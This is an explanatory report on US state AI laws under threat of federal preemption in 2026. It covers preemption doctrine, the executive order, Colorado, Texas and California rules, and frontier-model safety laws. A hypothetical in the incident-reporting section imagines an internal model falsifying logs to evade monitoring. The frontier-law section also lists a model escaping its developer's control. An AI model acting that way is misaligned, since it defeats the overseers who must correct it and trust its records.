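# How companies complied with conflicting state AI laws under threat of federal preemption in 2026

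## Why did companies face many state AI laws and no single federal one?

By 2026 most US states had at least one law governing how people and companies build, sell or use artificial intelligence there, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute to replace them. Some of these laws covered chatbots that talk to children, while others covered health insurers that use software to review claims, or the safety practices of companies that train the most powerful models. A company with customers or job applicants in twenty states could therefore have twenty sets of rules to check. President Trump wanted a single, light federal standard and was trying to get rid of the state laws without waiting for Congress, and federal officials argued that many of them should not exist.

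### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

American companies are subject to both federal and state law. Congress passes federal statutes, and federal agencies write regulations under powers that Congress gives them. Each state has its own legislature, governor and courts, and a general power to govern that the federal government lacks. Lawyers call this the "police power". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written for Congress, describes it as covering regulation for public health, safety and welfare. A state can therefore regulate a hiring tool or a chatbot without federal permission, and its law stands unless federal law or the Constitution overrides it.

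State attorneys general usually enforce such laws against companies. *What Attorneys General Do*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes them as the chief legal officers of their states, who advise state agencies and represent the public interest. Their staff take complaints from consumers and enforce state consumer protection laws, according to the association's *Consumer Protection Work*. The United States Attorney General, who runs the federal Justice Department, has no authority over them. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, by the association's count, so most answer to an electorate that may care more about chatbots and children than about federal AI policy.

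State AI laws generally distinguish developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their own business. A company can be both. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants and a hospital chain uses it to hire nurses, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. Many businesses that would never call themselves AI companies are deployers. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for corporate clients, lists new deployer duties for food delivery platforms, public utilities and health insurers' review agents.

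### When federal law overrides state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Valid federal law therefore displaces state law that conflicts with it or that Congress has chosen to override, which lawyers call preemption.

Congress can expressly preempt state law by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. When it deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it barred states from making laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. A state later tried to enforce guidelines on how airlines advertised their fares, and the Supreme Court held that the statute prevented it from doing so.

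A court can also infer preemption when Congress wrote no preemption clause, which is called implied preemption. Adkins and colleagues repeat the Supreme Court's example. If federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbade the sale of avocados with less than 8%, no avocado could satisfy both laws, so the state law would be preempted.

Federal law requires the label on a generic drug to match the label on the brand-name original. When patients sued generic manufacturers under state law for not adding stronger warnings, the Supreme Court held the claims preempted because the manufacturers could not have changed their labels on their own. A brand-name manufacturer lost the same argument because it could strengthen its label without prior federal approval. The Court has called the impossibility of obeying both laws a "demanding defense", and a company cannot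 establish it just by showing that obeying both is expensive.

Implied preemption can also apply when a company could comply with both state and federal law, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court once rejected state claims against a carmaker for leaving out a driver's airbag, reasoning that federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices while the public got used to airbags. It later allowed a state claim over rear seatbelts because giving manufacturers a choice was not an important federal goal in that case. In a few fields, including nuclear safety, courts have found federal regulation so dominant that it leaves no room for state regulation.

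Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear, although Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. But every kind of preemption requires a federal law that overrides the state one, and there was very little federal law on AI. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) doubted that many of the state laws the administration disliked would be vulnerable to a preemption claim without significant new federal regulation. Bullock added that a company burdened by a state law that existing federal regulations plausibly preempted could sue on its own behalf, but as of December 2025 knew of none that had done so against the best-known state AI laws.

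Preemption also does not resolve conflicts between two states' laws. If two states require different notices to job applicants, federal rules do not address the difference, and the employer sends both.

### Why an executive order could not cancel a state law

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to the president's own officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, another briefing for Congress, that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress delegated it. Neither Article II nor Congress gives the president a general power to strike down state statutes. An order is also easier to undo than a statute, since a later president can usually revoke it with a signature.

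On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told federal agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws. Its official text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), consists of instructions to federal officials, with deadlines. In it, Trump promised to work with Congress on a national standard, told two advisers to draft a legislative recommendation, and required agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". It does not suspend any state statute or excuse a company from obeying one. As Bullock put it, the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws."

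The order still mattered somewhat in practice. An agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation if Congress has given it that power, and the Justice Department can ask a judge to block a state law. But the state law remains binding until the agency or court acts. In early 2026, the law firm Manatt warned clients in *The Coming AI Preemption War* that state attorneys general were not part of the federal effort and that their enforcement authority "remains intact".

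### What Congress declined to do in 2025

Congress could have overridden the state laws. Supporters of preemption tried twice in 2025 to make that happen, each time by adding preemption to a large bill that Congress was likely to pass anyway.

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI regulation by putting a ten-year moratorium into Trump's tax and spending bill. By the time it reached a vote, the Senate version would only have kept states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, through an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats celebrated the result in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Thom Tillis, a Republican,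 cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. The rest of the bill passed the Senate by only 51 to 50, on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Trump signed it three days later without the moratorium.

The second attempt came in the autumn, with the annual defense bill. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the push, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Negotiators left it out of the compromise text despite Trump's support, MeriTalk reported. Trump signed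 the executive order on December 11.

These defeats came even though Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Much of the resistance came from state officials in both parties. More than 280 state lawmakers signed a letter against a ban on state AI laws, and 36 attorneys general made similar appeals, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). One Republican legislator from South Carolina told reporters that overregulation was a fair worry but that Washington had no right to stop a state from protecting its residents.

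Congress got no further in 2026. In March, the White House published a framework for the federal standard it wanted (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft followed in June, and leading members of both parties sharply criticized it, according to the Associated Press (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026, via ABC News). After most state legislatures had adjourned for the year, the law firm Epstein Becker Green told clients that preemption was unlikely in the near term (*AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up*, 2026).

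### How many state laws there were

By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted a total of 109 AI laws, according to a count from New York University's Center on Technology Policy that its director published in Tech Policy Press (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). At the same point in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121, and by the end of that year the total was 159 laws in 46 states.

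So the number of laws fell by about a tenth and the number of states passing them by about a quarter. Federal pressure may have kept some states out, as Brennen thinks, but part of the drop comes from the calendar. Texas and Nevada both passed AI laws in 2025, and neither holds a regular session in even-numbered years. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) had predicted a slower 2026 partly for that reason. Ten of the 21 states with no new AI law on July 1, including California, were also still in session. The states without new laws also didn't seem to be the ones with the most to fear from Trump or the most to gain by pleasing him. Among states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, 61% of Republican states and 69% of Democratic states had passed an AI law.

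The count includes 14 laws on companion chatbots (programs built to act as a friend or partner), at least six on health insurers' use of AI, and others on prices that software adjusts from moment to moment, professional licensing, and fake intimate images. It excludes 28 laws on data centers, which Brennen tallied separately. The center's AI category also includes rules for state agencies' own use of AI, which impose no direct duties on private companies.

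That breadth makes the headline number a poor guide to how much work a company had. The counts for 2025 differ enormously with the definition:

| Who counted | What they counted | Laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | AI laws of all kinds | 159 |
| MultiState, to November 21 | AI-related laws, broadly defined | 136 |
| MultiState, to November 21 | Those with duties for private developers or deployers | 26 |

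Nearly half of MultiState's 136 laws dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and most of those laws punish the person who makes or spreads the deepfake. In *The State of State AI* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, started from a narrower list of 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI and found that 20 had passed or were awaiting a governor's signature. Using different methods, the two organizations thus arrived at between 20 and 26 laws that a compliance department would need to read closely.

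The share was probably higher in 2026. The chatbot and health-insurer laws make up at least 20 of the 109, not counting the pricing and disclosure laws. The comparison is rough because the two years' figures come from different trackers, but it suggests that fewer new laws did not mean less work. The older laws also stayed on the books.

### Timeline, December 2025 to December 2026

- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
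- December 19, 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, as Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) records.
- January 2026: California's safety law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, takes effect.
- January 2026: The Justice Department sets up the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- March 11, 2026: The Commerce Department's deadline to list "onerous" state AI laws passes; the list was still missing at mid-year, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).
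- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes its recommendations for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws.
- April 2026: The Justice Department files in a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law.
- June 2026: A bipartisan House draft on AI meets criticism from both parties.
- By July 1, 2026: Colorado's legislature has sharply narrowed its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination.
- July 2026: Illinois joins California and New York as the third state with a frontier AI law, the three that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.
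- December 1, 2026: A technology trade group publishes its survey of the year's state AI laws, which Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, announces.

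## What did the state laws require of ordinary businesses, and where did they conflict?

Most state AI laws that applied to ordinary businesses covered either using software to make decisions about people or offering the public a chatbot. Colorado, Texas and California wrote broad rules affecting automated decisions, and a company operating in all three states had to reconcile quite different statutes. The safety laws for frontier developers applied to far fewer companies.

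### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 24-205* in May 2024. It covered any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. Consequential decisions were those about a person's job, education, credit, housing, health care, insurance, legal services or essential government services. A factor was substantial if it helped in the decision and could change the outcome, so software that ranked applicants for a human manager could easily qualify.

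Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado General Assembly defined this as unlawful differential "treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because of the word "impact", a company could be liable for a tool's results even if it didn't intend to discriminate. The word "unlawful" limited that liability somewhat, since not every statistical gap between groups is illegal.

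The duty of care came with a good deal of paperwork. Under the 2024 law, a property company with 200 employees that used a scoring tool to choose tenants would have needed a risk management program, an impact assessment at least once a year and after any substantial modification, and a separate annual check that the tool was not discriminating. It would have had to describe its AI systems on its website and notify applicants before deciding on their applications. A rejected applicant would have had a right to the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. If the company found that the tool had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

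The tool's developer would have had to give its customers documentation on training data, limitations and testing. It would also have had to warn them and the attorney general of discrimination risks within 90 days of learning that the tool had caused, or probably caused, discrimination. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the risk program, the assessments and the website statement.

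In return, courts would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it followed these requirements. A company that found and fixed its own violation also had a defense if it otherwise followed a recognized framework, such as the AI risk guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so individuals could not sue under it.

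### The delays, and a six-month gap

These duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), passed at a special session in August 2025, delayed them to June 30, 2026. The bill went from introduction to final passage in two days, according to Plural Policy's legislative record, *SB 25B-004* (2025).

On May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Most of the replacement, including the repeal of the 2024 act, takes effect only on January 1, 2027, though law firms told clients that Colorado had repealed its AI act. A few provisions, mainly those ordering the attorney general to write rules, applied at once, but none suspended the old duties. Under the text of the statutes, the 2024 duties therefore began on June 30, 2026 and were to stay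 in force for six months.

Companies had little reason to fear enforcement that summer. After a federal lawsuit challenged the original law, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reported, and nobody else had the power to. But his promise did not repeal the law, and it did not clearly extend into the autumn. A company that did nothing during the summer was relying on Weiser's restraint and on the lawsuit.

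### What Colorado dropped and kept

Colorado's 2026 law drops the duty of reasonable care, along with the risk programs, impact assessments, annual reviews, website statements and reports to the attorney general. The narrower law focuses on transparency (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It still gives people notice, an explanation after a bad outcome, a way to correct data and a human review.

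Colorado's new law applies to "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 law it was enough that the output could have changed the outcome. The new law no longer covers decisions about legal services, but it broadens the definition of who is protected. In addition to Colorado residents, whom the 2024 law already protected, it covers anyone a company evaluates for access to an opportunity in Colorado.

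The property company now has less to do. It can give the required advance notice through a prominent posting or link near where people apply. If the tool contributes to a rejection, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and to tell the applicant how to get more information. The applicant can then ask to correct factual errors, though not scores or opinions, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. The company and the developer must keep compliance records for at least three years.

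Colorado's law has special provisions for several industries. Insurers that follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms comply with the law for their insurance business. A lender that denies credit can rely on the notice federal law requires, if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements. Hospitals are exempt from most of the law when they treat patients but not when they hire, so a hospital chain that screens nursing applicants with software is still a deployer.

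The act leaves the state's existing anti-discrimination law in place and requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer. It also voids contract terms that make one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. Holland & Knight (2026) said contracts with AI vendors needed "immediate review" because of this change.

If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must send the company a notice and give it 60 days to fix the problem before suing. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement to offer a cure period expires in 2030. The act makes each violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and sets no separate penalty.

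Companies were still waiting for important details in the autumn. The attorney general must adopt rules under the act by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin. His office proposed rules on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and issued a revised draft on October 6. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The office had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw said gave businesses "nothing concrete to plan against". That offer does not bind the office, but the cure period in the statute does, so a company that makes an honest first mistake has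 more protection than the complaint suggests, at least if the attorney general considers the mistake curable.

### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state but requires very little of most private businesses. These businesses don't have to notify job applicants, assess their tools or offer appeals. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI applies to government agencies and health care providers.

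The act mostly bans developing or using AI for certain purposes. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". A company may not deliberately build or use a system to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The act also bans systems intended solely to infringe constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

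A Texas court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. The attorney general must first give written notice and wait 60 days. Unlike Colorado, Texas requires this notice period even for knowing or repeated violations. To cure a violation, the company must fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies to prevent another.

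A consumer's complaint on the attorney general's website is enough to start an investigation. The attorney general can then demand descriptions of the system's purpose, data, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring. The act doesn't require businesses to keep such records, but a business without them will struggle to answer. The act also protects companies that discover a violation through testing, or through an internal review if they substantially follow the NIST framework or a similar one.

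Governor Greg Abbott signed the act in June 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws. In a statement filed with the signed text, he promised that state agencies would act to protect federal funding if federal law ever barred state enforcement. Congress had not passed such a law, so the promise changed nothing for companies in Texas.

### California

California regulated automated decisions through rules under its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The state's privacy agency announced final approval of the rules on September 23, 2025, according to Mondaq's *California Privacy Regulations on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits and Risk Assessments*. The duties on automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's. Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* noted that the first risk assessments are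 due at the end of that year.

Many small firms fall outside California's rules, which apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three tests: annual revenue above roughly $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

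Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* lists four duties for a covered business that uses automated decisionmaking technology for a significant decision. The business must assess the risks beforehand, give notice before use, let people opt out, and let them obtain information about how the system handled their case. It can sometimes offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. The notice must explain how the technology works, what kinds of personal information affect its output, and what happens to people who opt out, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

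These duties apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency defended this narrow definition in its response to public comments, arguing that decisions without human involvement carry more risk. A business can therefore avoid these duties by having a person make a real decision, but having someone click "approve" on every recommendation would not be enough.

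### Chatbots and "nudification" tools

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, one of the more detailed new state laws on chatbots, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General, it requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI, and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For teenagers, operators must guard against sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. They may not present a chatbot's answers as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, and must report to the attorney general every year.

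An operator with good intentions could still violate this law by leaving out a safeguard. Texas's comparable bans apply only to companies that act intentionally, for example by building a chatbot to encourage self-harm or to imitate a child in sexual conversations.

Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Unlike most deepfake laws, the ban makes the company behind the tool responsible.

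### The main laws compared

The table covers the general laws on automated decisions and includes Colorado's 2024 law to show what changed.

| | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law | Texas | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Anyone developing or deploying AI in the state | Larger or data-heavy businesses whose technology replaces human decisions |
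| Main duty | Reasonable care against discrimination; impact assessments | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | No AI built or used with intent to discriminate or cause listed harms | Risk assessment, notice, opt-out or appeal, access |
| Effective date | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 for automated decisions |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; licensing agencies can add sanctions | Privacy agency and attorney general |
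| Maximum penalty | Set by the state's consumer protection act | Set by the state's consumer protection act | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day | Set by the state's privacy act |
| Cure period | None, but a defense for violations a company finds and fixes | 60 days, until 2030 | 60 days | None guaranteed |
| Private right to sue | No | No new right | No | Only over data breaches |

### Where one law was merely stricter

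Companies often called state laws "conflicting" when one state only required more than another. Colorado, for example, requires a notice to a rejected tenant, while the Texas act neither requires one nor forbids giving people more information than they are entitled to. A landlord in both states can send the notice only in Colorado, or send it to everyone and avoid running two systems.

The same is true of Minnesota's ban. A company that removes a nudification tool everywhere complies in Minnesota and breaks no law in Texas, because the Texas act does not require anyone to offer one. The company may lose customers, and it may object that one state has in effect set policy for the whole country, but neither problem prevents it from obeying both laws.

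Health care is a slightly harder case. Except in an emergency, Texas requires providers that use AI in treatment to tell the patient by the day treatment begins, even if the use of AI would be obvious. Colorado requires hospitals to give only a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with their other patients' rights notices. A hospital group with sites in both states could probably write one form that meets the Texas standard and hand it out at the first visit.

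### Where definitions and forms differed

Differences in definitions and forms probably caused more work. A company cannot always resolve them by following the stricter law, because neither law is stricter on every point.

Suppose the property company also has buildings in California and is large enough for that state's rules. Its software recommends which tenants to accept, using only what applicants write on the company's own forms, and a trained manager makes each decision. If the manager really weighs the recommendation against the rest of the application, California's rules on automated decisions don't apply, but Colorado's law does, because it covers recommendations that affect the outcome even when a human decides. If the company lets the software decide alone, California's rules also apply and require it to offer either an appeal to a human reviewer or an opt-out. Colorado's law has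 no equivalent opt-out.

The required notices also differ. California requires a detailed explanation by the time the business collects the personal information. Colorado accepts a short posting at that stage and requires the detail only after an adverse outcome. California entitles people to learn the specific output about them and how the business used it, while Colorado entitles them to learn the types and sources of their data. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules do not mention a right to correct data used in automated decisions, although the underlying privacy law has a general right to correct. A business could use one set of documents for both states if it included everything each state requires.

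Colorado's law also applies to some kinds of data that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). Even a company that operates only in Colorado faces overlapping rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* urged the state to align the new law with its own privacy act, which defines automated decisions differently and has separate requirements for notices and consumer rights. A single federal standard would remove the differences between states, but it would not remove the overlap within Colorado if it left state privacy laws alone.

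State laws can also treat the same contract differently. A Texas software vendor might have a standard clause requiring customers to cover its legal costs if someone sues over discrimination. In Colorado, that clause is void if the liability comes from the vendor's own acts. Including the clause is not illegal, but the vendor cannot rely on it there and needs other protection, such as insurance, which the Colorado act expressly allows.

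### Whether any two laws were impossible to obey together

State laws would truly conflict if a company could obey one only by breaking another. The most likely candidate is the difference between Texas, which tests for discrimination by intent, and states whose laws also cover discriminatory effects. Colorado's 2024 law was the clearest example of a law covering effects, but Colorado has since dropped its duty of care. The difference now remains mainly in older anti-discrimination laws and some states' hiring rules.

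On their face, the two approaches are compatible. The Texas clause on disparate impact limits what the attorney general can prove with statistics alone, but it does not require companies to ignore unequal effects or forbid them to fix them. An employer might test its hiring software, find that it rejects older applicants at a higher rate for no good reason, and remove the feature responsible. Doing so would strengthen its position under a law that looks at effects, without violating Texas law.

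Under the Texas act, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show intent, but it can still count alongside other evidence. If a company tests its tool to satisfy an effects law, finds a serious disparity and keeps using the tool unchanged, the Texas attorney general could cite that knowledge as a sign of intent. The risk there comes from ignoring the result, and the Texas act also gives companies a reason to test because it protects a company that discovers a violation that way.

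The two approaches could conflict over how an employer corrected unequal results. An employer might add points to the scores of applicants from one racial group. That is deliberate treatment by race, and if it violates state or federal civil rights law, the Texas act bans building or using AI for that purpose. If an effects law could be satisfied only in this way, the employer could not comply with both. Colorado's 2024 law required reasonable care, not equal results, and an employer could meet it by changing the criteria, improving the data or choosing another tool. The law's definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity, but no company had to use this exemption.

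An employer can follow both Colorado's record-keeping rule and Texas's rules on destroying biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and face scans. Both laws might apply to the same file if a Texan applies for a job in Denver through a video interview that scans faces. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for three years, but only those "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", such as software version numbers, change logs and documentation of fixes, so the employer can keep those and delete the scan.

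None of these pairs forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. A company could still find a conflict in a particular case, especially since Colorado's rules were not final in late October, but it would have to show that no change to its tool, notices or records could satisfy both states.

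## What did three states require of the largest AI developers?

California, New York and Illinois each passed a safety law for the companies that train the most powerful AI models. The three laws share most of their wording, so a developer can use largely the same documents in all three states. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed it closely.

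Only California's law was in force in 2026. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois delays two of its main duties by another year. Connecticut also regulates frontier developers through SB 5, a broader AI law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes any later training that refines the model.

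A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small lab owned by a big technology company therefore counts as large, while a startup that has spent heavily on training but sold little does not. The startup must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in California and New York, the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties only against large frontier developers.

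Businesses that only use these models have no duties under the three laws. An employer that screens applicants with software built on another company's frontier model can ignore these laws, but not those on automated decisions.

The laws address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three kinds of events: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. It does not cover a biased hiring tool, however many people the tool affects.

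### Safety frameworks and model reports

A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

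The developer chooses its own standards. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or requires a state to approve a model before release. But a developer must follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This gives companies some reason to make vague commitments in their frameworks.

The frameworks required by California and New York cover the same topics, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks identical despite this difference. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy California too.

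Developers must also publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report includes the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. All of this can go into a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model. Only Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

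The Illinois act does not require a framework until 2028, but it sets no such delay for transparency reports, so those start in 2027. For that first year, a large developer would have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. A developer that already has a framework for California should have no difficulty.

States also receive some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. California lets the developer set the alternative schedule itself, but in New York the state's oversight office must agree to it. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and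 keep the full text for five years.

### A safety incident found on a Monday

Suppose that all three laws are in force and that a large frontier developer operates in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, its engineers find that a model used inside the company has been falsifying logs to get around monitoring. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this behavior, and the engineers conclude that it materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has been hurt, but this is a "critical safety incident" under all three laws. The company has the following deadlines:

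- **Tuesday, January 12, 9 a.m.:** If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must have told an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. All three states set this 24-hour limit.
- **Thursday, January 14, 9 a.m.:** The company must have reported to New York's oversight office, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Both states allow 72 hours.
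- **Tuesday, January 26:** The company must have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services, which allows 15 days.

A report sent to all three states by Thursday morning meets all the ordinary deadlines. It can be short. The Illinois act requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened, and the reporting systems in the other two states require much the same information. The company can correct or expand its report later in any of the three states. A company that also has to report in New York and Illinois therefore gains little from California's extra twelve days, except time to send California a fuller account.

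It may be harder to tell when the 72 hours begin. Suppose the engineers saw suspicious logs on Monday but did not confirm the cause until Friday. In Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If Monday's logs were enough, the deadline passed on Thursday, before the engineers were sure. New York uses the same test but also mentions 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident occurred. A company that waited until Friday might argue that it was still on time in New York, but this would be risky. California counts from "discovering" the incident and does not define the word.

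Developers do not have to report every serious event under these provisions. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. Laws on data breaches or disclosure to investors might still apply.

New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) proposes sharing such reports among states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states without their own frontier AI law, but developers would still have to report separately to California and Illinois.

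### How New York changed its law to match California's

New York's original bill was tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers pass amendments they had agreed with her, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with one based largely on California's.

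The amendments changed which companies had the heaviest duties. The original bill covered models that passed the computing threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final act replaces the cost test with California's revenue test. A company with $200 million in revenue that spent $150 million on computing for one model would have met the cost test, but now has only the lighter duties.

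The final RAISE Act sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version, according to the news site PYMNTS. The final act also drops the earlier version's requirement for an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

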